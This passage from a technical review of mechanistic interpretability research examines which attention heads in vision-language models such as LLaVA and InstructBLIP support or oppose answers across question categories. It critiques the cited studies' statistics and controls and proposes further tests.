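|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, supporting | 17 | 15 |
| LLaVA, opposing | 27 | 28 |
| InstructBLIP, supporting | 22 | 21 |
| InstructBLIP, opposing | 28 | 28 |

For supporting heads, the actual categories rank first in both models. If the categories were unrelated to the lists, there would be a 1 in 105 chance of this happening in a given model. In InstructBLIP, grouping vehicles with the two kinds of relationship does almost as well.

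For opposing heads, the categories tie for first in InstructBLIP and for second in LLaVA. So which heads oppose a prediction also depends on the category, even though a few of them are on nearly every list.

The layers are less consistent. The patching experiments with edited images suggested that both models connect image and text earlier for objects than for attributes and relationships. The supporting heads in LLaVA follow that order, with a median layer of 10 for objects, 13.5 for attributes and 11 for relationships. Those in InstructBLIP don't, with medians of 11, 10 and 10. The two methods measure different things, and a head can matter in a layer well before or after the one where most of the image information reaches the text.

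### Three heads that make opposing heads look general

L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11 are on all seven of LLaVA's opposing lists, so they add 3 to every overlap. Removing them changes the picture:

| LLaVA lists | Heads per list | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 10 | 3.4 (34%) | 0.8 (8%) |
| Opposing | 10 | 5.4 (54%) | 3.6 (36%) |
| Opposing, without the three heads | 7 | 2.4 (34%) | 0.6 (9%) |

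The remaining opposing heads overlap by almost exactly the same share of the list as the supporting heads do, both within and between categories. Most of them are not general, since 25 of the 37 different heads on LLaVA's opposing lists appear on only one list.

When the three late heads are excluded, nearly all the remaining overlap within categories comes from objects. L12.H2, L7.H2 and L9.H27 oppose the right answer on all three kinds of object question. Colour and material share none of the remaining opposing heads, and actions and spatial position share only L0.H11.

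Wang and colleagues also write that LLaVA's opposing heads often concentrate near the last layers, which they suggest may reflect drifting attention or overfitting. This concentration also comes from the same three heads, which fill 21 of the 70 places on the opposing lists. Heads in layers 0 to 15 fill 48 of the other 49 places.

InstructBLIP is better evidence that opposing heads are general. Only L30.H30 is on all seven of its opposing lists, and without it the average overlaps are still 4.6 within categories and 3.1 between them. L0.H30 and L6.H10 are on six lists each, and L12.H25 and L10.H12 are on five. Removing the three most common heads, as in LLaVA, lowers the averages to 3.0 and 1.7. The overlap between categories is still higher than the 1.4 for supporting heads, even though the lists are shorter.

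In LLaVA, three heads in late layers oppose the right answer in every category, and the other opposing heads depend on the category about as much as supporting heads do. In InstructBLIP, a larger group of heads, mostly in early and middle layers, opposes the right answer on many kinds of question.

### One answer format for every question

Every question asks for "Yes or No", so a head that affects how the model writes its answer could be on every list, whatever the question is about.

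Suppose LLaVA gives the wrong answer "Yes" a probability of 0.65, the right answer "No" 0.25, and line breaks or other formatting 0.10. A late head makes formatting more likely without changing the ratio between "Yes" and "No". If removing the head cuts the probability of formatting to zero, both answers gain in proportion, and "No" rises to 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28. The head would look like an opposing head for objects, attributes and relationships. Removing it would also raise the right answer's probability when the model is correct, so it would never be listed as a supporting head.

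L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11 fit this pattern, since they are on all seven opposing lists and no supporting list. When Wang and colleagues decoded the layers' outputs into words, the last attention layer tended to produce line breaks and full stops, which they took as a sign that it structures the output. This evidence is indirect. It comes from a few examples of whole layers, so it doesn't show what any single head does. A head that always pushes toward "yes" or always toward "no" could also be on all seven opposing lists.

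Measuring the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" would distinguish these explanations, because a head that only promotes formatting does not change that difference. A broader test would check whether the three heads still lower the score of the right word on open questions, such as "What is the woman holding?"

The shared format is a weaker objection to the results for supporting heads, because a head that makes the model start with "Yes" or "No" should support the right answer on every kind of question, and no supporting head is on more than four lists. Differences in wording between categories matter more for these heads. But the opening "Is there a" can't fully explain which heads are on the object lists. LLaVA's supporting list for animals shares six heads with the list for vehicles but only three with the list for indoor items, even though the questions in all three categories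 use the same wording.

Rewording the colour and position questions as "Is there...?" questions would show how much the wording matters. "Is the shirt blue?" could become "Is there a blue shirt in this picture?", and "Is the man right of the horse?" could become "Is there a man right of the horse in this picture?" If the heads that support the reworded questions were mostly those already found for objects, the original categories would partly reflect sentence structure. If they were mostly those found for colour and spatial position, the case for semantic categories would be much stronger.

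### The recurring head numbers

The three heads that dominate LLaVA's opposing lists are all numbered 11. Heads with this number fill 14 of the 70 places on LLaVA's supporting lists and 30 of the 70 on its opposing lists.

Repeated heads inflate these figures, so it is better to count each head once. LLaVA's lists contain 83 different heads, and 12 of them have the number 11. An even spread would give each number two or three heads. If the heads were drawn at random, the probability of any number appearing 12 times would be well below one in a thousand. In InstructBLIP, 7 of the 63 different heads have the number 30, compared with about two under an even spread. Some number would appear that often by chance about one time in ten, so InstructBLIP's pattern may just reflect a few heads that are on many lists.

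If the cause in LLaVA is a coding error that splits the layer's output after the output matrix is applied, "head 11" is entries 1,408 to 1,535 of each 4,096-entry residual vector. The categories would then share parts of the residual stream rather than attention heads.

Block 11 includes position 1,415, where the residual stream can hold unusually large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few values in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical value, and that they occur at positions 1,415 and 2,533 of the vector whatever the input. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B has them at the same two positions.

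This match is too weak to explain the pattern. With two such positions and 32 blocks, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of them falls in block 11. Position 2,533 falls in block 19, but heads numbered 19 fill only 2 of LLaVA's 140 places. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026), a study of these values in 25 vision-language models, describes MLP blocks as the components that write them. Overwriting part of an attention layer's output wouldn't remove what an MLP block had written.

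A simple test for the coding error is to swap heads 11 and 5 in every layer, along with their matrices, which doesn't change the model's answers. If the code separates heads correctly, number 5 should take number 11's places on the lists. If the code divides the output after the output matrix, number 11 will keep its places, because the swap doesn't change the layer's output.

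## Evidence on shared heads from other tasks and models

Wang and colleagues compared heads across seven kinds of yes/no question. Other researchers have also tested whether tasks share heads, but they divided the tasks differently, and their results seem to conflict. One group found heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that matter in every task it tried. Another found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two closely related tasks share only three of their top fifty heads, about as many as expected by chance.

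### Heads that matter in every task

Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads that matter in all three of their image collections, which cover objects and actions, attributes (colour, shape and texture) and emotions. They swapped photographs and also altered the question by replacing both answer options with wrong options from another example, so "happy or angry" might become "sad or surprised". They called a head universal if, for every task and alteration, its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations above the average.

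They name seven universal heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B: L16.H24, L18.H10, L18.H30, L19.H15, L21.H30, L28.H2 and L31.H27. The list is slightly uncertain, because their table has L28.H7 in place of L28.H2 and an appendix mentions only six heads. In BLIP they name three cross-attention heads. L3.H0 mattered both when they altered the question and when they altered the image, L0.H11 only when they altered the question, and L5.H3 only when they altered the image.

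Chance can't explain the result for LLaVA. Three collections and two alterations make six tests. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two standard deviations or more above its average, so at most a fifth of the heads can pass each test. If a head's six results were independent, the expected number of LLaVA's 1,024 heads that pass all six would be at most 1,024 × 0.2⁶, or about 0.07.

The heads may be universal because of the answer format. Every question offered two options, and the model had to reply with one. A head that carries the chosen word to the end of the prompt would respond to a change in either the picture or the options, whether the question was about puppies, buildings or faces. Other heads could still recognize each of these. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that LLaVA's universal heads don't attend to the relevant part of the image.

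Such a head might matter less for a yes/no question, because "yes" doesn't name anything in the picture. That could be one reason none of the seven is among the eight supporting heads that Wang and colleagues found common to a whole category in the same model.

A count of universal heads also leaves out heads that matter only in some conditions. Golovanevsky and colleagues list 12 more heads in LLaVA that stand out only when the image changes and two only when the question changes. They don't give separate lists for objects, actions and attributes in LLaVA, so their results show that some heads serve all three but not how many serve only one.

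### Similar objects use similar heads

Kim and colleagues used head attribution to compare heads within one category, objects. They chose objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B had named correctly in at least ten photographs and used up to 15 photographs of each. They plotted each photograph's coefficients with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a two-dimensional plot.

Photographs of the same object tended to group together, even when the object's size and position varied. Similar kinds of objects, such as different animals, were also usually close together. The pattern also appeared in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

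A t-SNE map keeps similar points close together but distorts larger distances, so it can't show how many heads two objects share. The paper's examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B give a rough idea. These are the five heads with the highest coefficients for three photographs:

| Photograph | Top five heads |
|---|---|
| Dog | L15.H22, L14.H26, L20.H5, L14.H29, L16.H4 |
| Boat | L17.H9, L14.H29, L18.H12, L20.H12, L17.H18 |
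| Doughnut | L17.H30, L14.H29, L20.H5, L15.H22, L17.H18 |

The dog and the doughnut share three heads, the boat and the doughnut share two, and the dog and the boat share one. Two random sets of five heads would share about 0.02 on average. Even unrelated objects can therefore share some of their most important heads, but three examples are too few to establish a general rate.

A shared head can carry different information for different images. When Kim and colleagues decoded the output of L20.H5 into words, they got "dog" and "dogs" for the dog but "bread" and "cookies" for the doughnut. L15.H22 behaved similarly. These heads seem to pass on the identity of whichever object is in the image. Across a larger set of images, they found one cluster of heads that contributed to most images and another that contributed only to some.

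In a test with 300 photographs, sketches and clip-art images, pictures of the same object still had similar coefficients even when their styles differed. Rewording the question barely changed the coefficients, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 for every version.

If rewording a question hardly changes which heads matter, wording is less likely to explain the differences between Wang and colleagues' lists. But Wang and colleagues' scores are more sensitive to wording than Kim and colleagues', because Wang and colleagues removed whole heads, while Kim and colleagues blocked only image information.

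The similarity figures also lack a baseline. A value of 0.91 would mean little if photographs of different objects reached 0.90 with the same question. Because the right answer was always the object's name, images of the same object also shared an answer. The groups could therefore reflect heads that help produce the word "dog" rather than heads that recognize dogs. Asking for each object's colour would help distinguish these explanations, because a brown dog and a brown chair would then have the same answer.

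Kim and colleagues noticed that important heads are distributed similarly in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which use the same language model. They suggest that the language model partly determines the role of each head. If so, finding the same heads in both models would be weaker evidence than finding them in two unrelated models.

### Recognizing, locating and relating objects

Two studies from 2026 used almost the same experiment to compare tasks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared locating an object with recognizing that it is present. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, compared locating an object with judging its position relative to another. Both groups patched one head at a time between photographs with and without an object, and ranked the heads by mediation fraction.

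The model had to give the coordinates of a box around the object for localization and answer a yes/no question for the other task. Liu and colleagues used photographs from What's Up, a benchmark that shows household objects to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind one another. Each group used about 50 pairs of images per model.

If two lists of *k* heads come from a model with *N* heads, the number they share by chance is $E = k^2/N$ on average. Lists of different lengths are easier to compare on a common scale:

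$$C = \frac{O - E}{k - E}$$

Here *O* is the observed overlap. *C* is 0 when the lists share only as many heads as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. The papers give the observed overlaps. The overlaps expected by chance, shown in brackets, and *C* come from this calculation.

| Localization compared with | Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 50 | *C* for top 50 |
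|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 2 (0.10) | 20 (2.4) | 0.37 |
| Recognizing the object | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | not given | 15 (1.6) | 0.28 |
| Recognizing the object | InternVL3.5-8B | 1,152 | 1 (0.09) | 18 (2.2) | 0.33 |
| Judging relative position | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 2 (0.10) | 7 (2.4) | 0.10 |
| Judging relative position | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | 3 (0.06) | 3 (1.6) | 0.03 |
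| Judging relative position | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 784 | 2 (0.13) | 3 (3.2) | 0.00 |

Schaumlöffel and colleagues list the top 50 heads for recognizing an object and the top 50 for locating it. The lists share eight to ten times as many heads as expected by chance, although the researchers call the overlap limited.

The overlap between localization and relative position is much weaker. Among the top 50 heads, it is clearly above chance only in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two random lists of 50 would share at least three heads more than half the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about one time in five in LLaVA-1.5-13B. However, the overlap in the top ten is well above chance in all three models, so a few of the most important heads seem to serve both tasks.

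The values for LLaVA-1.5-7B are close to those from Wang and colleagues' lists for the same model. On this scale, their supporting lists overlap by an average of 0.33 within a category and 0.07 between categories. Recognizing and locating an object overlap about as much as two tasks from one category (0.37), while locating an object and judging its relative position overlap about as much as tasks from different categories (0.10). The methods and list lengths differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

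Among the top ten heads, localization overlaps with relative position at least as much as with recognition, but among the top fifty it overlaps far more with recognition. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, extending the localization and relative-position lists from ten heads to fifty adds no shared heads. Wang and colleagues published only the top ten, so longer lists might also change the conclusions about their categories.

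### Allowing for layers

The chance levels in the table assume that every head is equally likely to be on a list, but the important heads are concentrated in a few layers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found most of LLaVA's important heads in layers 11 to 16, which contain 192 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If both 50-head lists came entirely from these layers, chance alone would produce an overlap of 50²/192, or about 13 heads. The right chance level for recognition and localization is therefore between 2.4 and 13 heads, and the observed overlap of 20 may be only about 1.5 times chance.

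The same correction strengthens the case that localization and relative position use separate heads. Liu and colleagues found that both had their strongest effects in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-13B. Those layers contain 240 heads, so two lists of 50 drawn entirely from them would share about 10 heads by chance, though the exact number depends on how many of the 50 come from each layer. The actual lists share only three, so the two tasks may use different heads in the same layers.

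### Whether the relation task measures relations

When Liu and colleagues tested the models on the relation task with four options, LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right one 24.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 40.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 96.1%. For the patching experiment, they used a yes/no version and kept only examples that the model had answered correctly. But a model can get some of these right by guessing, and the heads found on those examples may just push it toward "yes". The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore the most informative.

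Erasing an object also changes more than the relation. If the question is "Is the mug to the left of the plate?" and the mug is erased, any head that detects mugs can help restore the original "yes", even if it carries no information about left and right. This should increase the measured overlap between the heads for relative position and those for localization, so it is unlikely to explain why the overlap is low. A cleaner test would use two photographs of the same mug and plate in different arrangements.

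The answer format could have the opposite effect. A head that helps write numbers matters for coordinates but not for "yes", which lowers the overlap between tasks. But both studies compared coordinates with yes/no answers, so answer format can't easily explain why localization shares more heads with recognition than with relative position.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues calculated the mediation fraction from perplexity, while Liu and colleagues used the average negative log probability. This difference could change which heads are included in the lists. In the earlier example of a missing dog, the head that raised the probability of "yes" from 0.10 to 0.20 scored 0.57 with perplexity, but it would score 0.33 with the log probability.

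### Different lists can still depend on each other

Both groups also removed heads in order of importance by setting their outputs to zero. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing the heads for recognition sharply reduced localization accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that removing the heads for localization strongly reduced accuracy on relative position. In both cases, removing heads with little measured importance reduced accuracy much less.

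Both groups favour the explanation that the tasks share intermediate steps, so a head can be essential to a task without being near the top of that task's list. Another explanation is that removing many influential heads damages the model in general. Removing heads with little measured importance is a weak control for this, because the researchers chose those heads for having almost no effect. A stronger control would remove heads that matter equally for an unrelated task, such as reading text in an image.

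A further experiment suggests that the tasks need different information. Liu and colleagues replaced the image tokens covering the target object with an average token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's localization score for that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on relative position fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The researchers conclude that a model can judge a relation without knowing the object's exact boundaries. The replaced tokens might still have revealed the object's position, since a mug-shaped blank area shows roughly where the mug was. Even so, that rough position would have helped the model much more with the relation than with the box.

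### Heads that specify a relation

Relations can also differ from one another. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, selected heads separately for each relation in OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Using photographs from GQA, they studied seven spatial relations, such as "above" and "behind", and five actions, such as "carrying" and "riding". They also used artificial images for four of the spatial relations. Their method has four steps:

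1. Show the model four images, each with the names of two objects in the same relation. Then show a fifth image with the name of one object, and have the model name the other.
2. Average each head's output at the last token over many such prompts.
3. Insert that average into a prompt whose four examples show mixed relations, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add together the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest rise. The sum is the function vector for that relation.

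Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model apply the relation without examples. For instance, the vector for "above" should make it name whatever is above the object in the prompt.

Step 2 averages over many images, which removes most of the information about any one of them and leaves mainly information about which relation to look for. These heads therefore specify the relation, as the words "right of" do in one of Wang and colleagues' questions. They don't necessarily detect that the man in the picture is right of the horse.

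The vectors themselves had modest effects. On artificial images of objects that the researchers had held back, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 21.3% of questions correctly with four examples and 23.3% with the function vector instead. With 1,000 test images, that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 72.2% only after Fu and colleagues trained the vector on other images. Training can add information that the ten heads never produced, so the larger figure is weak evidence about the heads. OpenFlamingo-4B improved only from 11% to 13.6%.

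Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to represent diagonal relations such as "above left", calculating the weights from one solved example. With the combined vectors, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 45.1% of questions about diagonal relations correctly, compared with 28.7% when it was given four examples instead.

Relations can have different function vectors and still share heads. The same ten heads could write one vector for "above" and another for "below", just as L20.H5 in LLaVA passes on information about both dogs and doughnuts. Comparing the lists of ten heads would show whether relations share them. The relations in the GQA photographs include both spatial positions and actions, so the lists could also show whether relationships form a single category, as Wang and colleagues assume.

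### Heads that write particular words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, divided heads by the words they write instead of the questions they help with. They collected each head's outputs over many prompts in a matrix *H* and approximated it using only the unembedding vectors of a chosen set of words, such as colours or countries:

$$H \approx W D_{\text{words}}$$

Each row of $D_{\text{words}}$ is the vector for one word, and *W* contains the weights. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that this approximation explains. A head whose outputs encode only countries would score close to 1 for country names.

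In Mistral-7B, a text model, Basile and colleagues found heads associated with months (L25.H14), nationalities (L24.H20) and numbers (L30.H28). They then reversed the sign of the outputs of the heads that scored highest for countries. With eight or more heads reversed, the model got noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country, and declined more slowly on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. They also report that changing about 1% of heads can suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in vision-language models, in tasks such as image classification and captioning.

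Reversing a head's output is a stronger change than removing it. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "France", removing its output lowers its direct contribution by 0.5, to zero, while reversing it lowers the contribution by 1.0, to -0.5.

These results support specialization, but they may not apply to yes/no questions, which can't be answered with a colour or a country. The method also selects heads with an obvious specialty, so it would probably give a low score to a head like L20.H5, whose output relates to many different things.

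### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result on sharing | Expected by chance | Heads measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, LLaVA | Objects and actions, attributes, emotions | 7 heads common to all | Below 0.1 | Supporting |
| Kim and colleagues | Different objects | Similar objects form groups | No baseline | Both signs, not separated |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Recognizing and locating an object | 15 to 20 of the top 50 | 1.6 to 2.4 | Supporting |
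| Liu and colleagues | Locating an object and judging relative position | 3 to 7 of the top 50 | 1.6 to 3.2 | Supporting |
| Fu and colleagues | Spatial relations and actions | A separate list for each relation | No baseline | Supporting |
| Basile and colleagues | Sets of words | A separate ranking for each set | No baseline | Both signs, not separated |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can have a few heads that serve many tasks and many more that serve only some. The two studies used methods that favor different kinds of heads. Golovanevsky and colleagues counted the heads common to all their tasks, while Basile and colleagues looked for specialized heads that write a narrow set of words.

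How many heads two tasks share also depends on how finely researchers divide the tasks. Dogs and horses are more alike than objects and relations, so one would expect them to share more heads. Wang and colleagues' lists fit this, since animals and vehicles share six of ten supporting heads in LLaVA. A claim that two tasks "use different heads" therefore means little unless their overlap is compared with that of two more similar tasks.

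An object's position has no clear category in Wang and colleagues' scheme. Their attribute questions cover only colour and material, but position in the image is also a property of a single object. The large overlap between the heads for recognizing and locating an object is therefore evidence of sharing between objects and attributes only if position counts as an attribute, rather than as part of recognizing the object.

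Attributes such as colour and material are the least tested part of the claim. Of the studies that counted shared heads, only Golovanevsky and colleagues included attributes, and they pooled colour with shape and texture. None of these counts compares attributes directly with relationships.

### Opposing heads are mostly untested

Wang and colleagues also claim that opposing heads are widely shared, but these studies offer almost no evidence on that. Golovanevsky and colleagues and Fu and colleagues selected only heads with large positive effects, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues didn't compare their negative values between tasks.

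The score that Basile and colleagues use doesn't distinguish supporting heads from opposing ones, because the weights in *W* can be negative. A head that always lowers the logits of colour words would score as highly for colours as one that always raises them.

Only Liu and colleagues tested negative heads directly, by removing the heads with the most negative mediation fractions a few at a time. Accuracy declined gradually, by an amount that depended on the model, whereas it should have risen if these heads had opposed the right answer. They conclude that a negative value often means that the restored output conflicts with the altered image, not that the head does harm in normal use.

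This is consistent with the gain in accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported for LLaVA. They used removal both to choose their opposing heads and to test them, so a gain was likely. Liu and colleagues chose heads by patching and tested them by removal, which is a harder test to pass.

Their experiment also can't show whether localization and relative position share opposing heads, because they combined the two tasks when they ranked the negative heads. Ranking the heads by ablation separately for each task in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would give the first comparison of this kind in a model that does both tasks well.

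## Testing a set of heads against random heads and by changing it

If a list of supporting heads is right, strengthening those heads should improve a model's answers. Weakening the heads on a list of opposing ones should do the same. Wang and colleagues tested their lists by rescaling the heads' outputs without changing the model's weights. An improvement is evidence for a list only if the same change to other heads doesn't produce it.

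### Rescaling the selected heads

The size of the change depends on the head's ablation score. Let $c^h$ be the size of the score that put head *h* on its list, without its sign. Equations 8 to 10 turn it into a factor between 0 and 1 and apply it to the head's output:

$$\lambda^h = \frac{c^h - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} \qquad\quad \tilde z^h = \begin{cases}(1+\lambda^h)\,z^h & \text{supporting}\\ (1-\lambda^h)\,z^h & \text{opposing}\end{cases}$$

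The minimum and maximum come from the head's own list. Suppose the scores on a supporting list run from 0.01 to 0.05, and one head scores 0.03. Its factor is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.5, so its output grows by half. If it used to add 0.4 directly to the logit of "yes", it now adds about 0.6. If an opposing head's score were halfway between the minimum and maximum of its list, its output would shrink by half.

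The rule always doubles the output of the strongest supporting head and sets the output of the strongest opposing head to zero, however small their effects are. The weakest head on each list gets a factor of 0, which leaves its output unchanged, so only nine heads on a list of ten change. The rule also contradicts itself for the four InstructBLIP heads on both colour lists, because it would have to amplify and shrink the same output.

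Rescaling raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.72% to 89.48%. Removing the ten opposing heads raised it to 88.51%, and removing the ten supporting heads lowered it to 82.34%. Removing ten random heads left it almost unchanged, at 84.57%. These are LLaVA's results for each kind of question, in percent:

| Questions | Unedited | Without opposing heads | Without supporting heads | Without ten random heads | Rescaled |
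|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76.13 | 79.73 | 74.40 | 76.00 | 80.27 |
| Material | 78.84 | 83.77 | 75.62 | 78.92 | 85.31 |
| Indoor items | 83.80 | 88.58 | 79.64 | 83.13 | 89.77 |
| Animals | 96.45 | 97.01 | 95.33 | 96.36 | 97.10 |
| Vehicles | 90.29 | 92.70 | 89.20 | 90.11 | 92.87 |
| Actions | 88.21 | 92.89 | 86.44 | 88.08 | 93.29 |
| Spatial position | 77.85 | 85.33 | 73.18 | 77.79 | 88.92 |

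The published averages leave out indoor items. The main results give the unedited model's accuracy on objects as 93.37%, which is the mean for animals and vehicles alone, but with indoor items it is 90.18%. The omission makes little difference to the overall pattern of results. If every question counts equally, accuracy is 84.5% for the unedited model, 88.8% without opposing heads, 81.9% without supporting heads, 84.3% without random heads and 89.9% after rescaling.

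Removing the opposing heads lets LLaVA answer about 552 more questions correctly, and rescaling lets it answer about 691 more. Most of the gain from rescaling therefore seems to come from suppressing the opposing heads. Wang and colleagues didn't test amplification alone, so the remaining 139 answers could come from amplifying the supporting heads or from only partly removing the weaker opposing heads.

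### Choosing and testing heads on the same questions

Wang and colleagues measured the gains on the same questions they used to choose the heads. Some heads will have been selected by chance, and removing them will also help by chance on those questions.

In the earlier example of 38 wrong answers on animal questions, the ten highest-scoring heads would average about +0.022 each even if no head had a real effect. If these apparent effects added up, removing all ten heads would raise the right answer's probability by about 0.22 on those 38 questions, but the expected rise on new questions would be zero. For the 432 wrong answers on spatial position, the same calculation gives a spurious rise of about 0.06.

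Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by finding heads on random samples of 10% to 50% of the questions. But they tested the edited model on the full set, which contains the sample. Even so, the sample can't explain all of the improvement with heads from 20% of the questions. LLaVA's average accuracy over the three categories (now including indoor items) rose from 83.57% to 88.44%, a gain of 4.87 points. The unedited model gets 16.43% of questions wrong, so correcting every mistake in the sample would add at most 0.2 × 16.43 = 3.29 points. At least 1.58 points must therefore come from the other 80% of questions, which means accuracy on those questions rose by at least 2.0 points.

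For spatial position, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 7.9 points on new questions. This holds if the samples were drawn evenly from all kinds of question and had a typical share of errors, which should be roughly true over the ten repetitions. So chance selection can't explain the whole gain on GQA. The gain could still come from a shift toward "yes" or "no" that happens to correct the model's errors.

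The significance tests add less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random "folds" of 100 questions each, measured the difference in accuracy on every fold, and ran a t-test on the 1,000 differences. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{SD of the differences}/\sqrt{\text{number of folds}}}$$

The number of folds is arbitrary, since a computer can draw any number of them from the same questions, and *t* grows with that number. For attributes, the published mean of 7.92 points and standard deviation of 2.96 give *t* = 85. With the same mean and standard deviation, ten folds would have given about 8.5, and 100,000 folds about 850.

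Scaling the standard deviation to the real number of questions gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. For the 2,800 attribute questions, this is 2.96 × √(100/2,800), or about 0.56 points. The gain on attributes is 5.3 points, more than nine times as large, so it would be statistically significant in a proper test. But the average gain over the folds should also be close to 5.3 points, and the reported average is 7.92. The figures for relationships differ in a similar way (9.57 points over the folds and 7.37 in the main results), and Wang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch.

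### Results on other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also applied the heads and factors from GQA to two other collections of questions, which is a cleaner test because those questions had no part in the selection. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, popular objects | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| POPE, adversarial (objects that often appear together) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
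| POPE, random objects | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| COCO-QA, colour | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| COCO-QA, objects | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| COCO-QA, location | 1.14 | 1.62 |

Every result is positive, so the selected heads have some effect beyond the questions used to select them. For LLaVA, heads selected using GQA did slightly better on POPE than heads that Wang and colleagues found using a fifth of POPE.

The gains on POPE are much smaller than on GQA, even though some of the questions are nearly identical. LLaVA gained 6.0 points on GQA's indoor items, which include "Is there a mirror in this picture?", but only 0.8 to 1.8 points on POPE, which includes "Is there a chair in the image?" The photographs and the choice of objects also differ, so choosing the heads on the same questions used to test them may not fully explain the gap. Part of the POPE gain also comes from answering "yes" more often, as the recall figures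 showed earlier.

The transfer tests have no control with random heads, and Wang and colleagues don't say which of the seven GQA lists they used for which questions. Using the animal heads on colour questions and the colour heads on animal questions would have tested directly whether supporting heads are specific to a category.

### Random heads from the same layers

The random control on GQA also has a weakness. Wang and colleagues drew its ten heads without regard to layer, but changes to some layers affect the answer more than changes to others. Every LLaVA opposing list contains a head from each of the last three layers, while ten random heads would include fewer than one from those layers on average. If removing almost any head in the last layers improved accuracy slightly, removing the opposing list would improve accuracy more than removing the random heads, even if none of the listed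 heads were special.

A layer-matched control removes this explanation. For each head on a list, the researcher draws a different head from the same layer. LLaVA's supporting heads for colour include two in layer 16 and one each in layers 0, 6, 7, 11, 15, 22, 24 and 26. A matched set would have two other heads from layer 16 and one from each of the remaining eight layers.

One random set isn't enough, because random sets differ from each other. In InstructBLIP, removing ten random heads raised accuracy on actions by 1.0 point and lowered it on spatial position by 1.1. Wang and colleagues report a single value for each kind of question, so there is no way to tell how far other draws would have spread. If a researcher makes *R* draws and *b* of them do at least as well as the selected heads, the rank p-value is

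$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random draw of heads, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however large the difference between the chosen heads and the random ones. With 20 draws the minimum is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004.

### Two claims about heads that look at the image

Two studies from 2026 show why comparing against a single random draw of heads is a problem in vision-language models. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to whichever part of an image the model is describing. They used 500 comic strips, each with six panels in a row, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, what was happening in each panel. A head's "gaze score" is the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the panel being asked about, averaged over all panels and strips.

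They then forced the attention of the 100 highest-scoring heads onto one panel and asked a general question about the strip. A language model judged which panel the answer described, and its judgment matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance and 14.6% when they changed random heads. Forcing the attention of all 1,152 heads onto one panel produced gibberish. On ordinary photographs, the vision-language model named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

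The method worked much less well on the LLaVA family, reaching 39.0% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where random heads reached 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that such heads may form only when training adjusts the image encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's training doesn't do.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around an object from a description. They scored each head by how much attention it directed from the answer's tokens to the correct region, and called the top 20 "visual retrieval heads". Masking these heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. With the retrieval heads masked, the models still mostly produced valid boxes but put them in the wrong place, which is evidence against general damage to the models.

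This study also includes an experiment close to the one missing from V-SEAM. Park and colleagues found the heads using only the box-drawing task, then masked them on other kinds of question. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for three of their seven benchmarks:

| Model | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −23.3 | −32.2 | −22.4 |
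| Qwen3-VL-8B | −23.8 | −41.3 | −13.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | −25.5 | −35.8 | −21.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −18.2 | −27.0 | −12.8 |

Masking random heads changed these results by at most 2.0 points. The models evidently use some of the same heads to find an object, name its attributes and judge its position. A question about the colour of a tarp requires finding the tarp first, so the test doesn't rule out further heads used only for colour, but it makes it unlikely that attributes and relationships rely on entirely separate sets.

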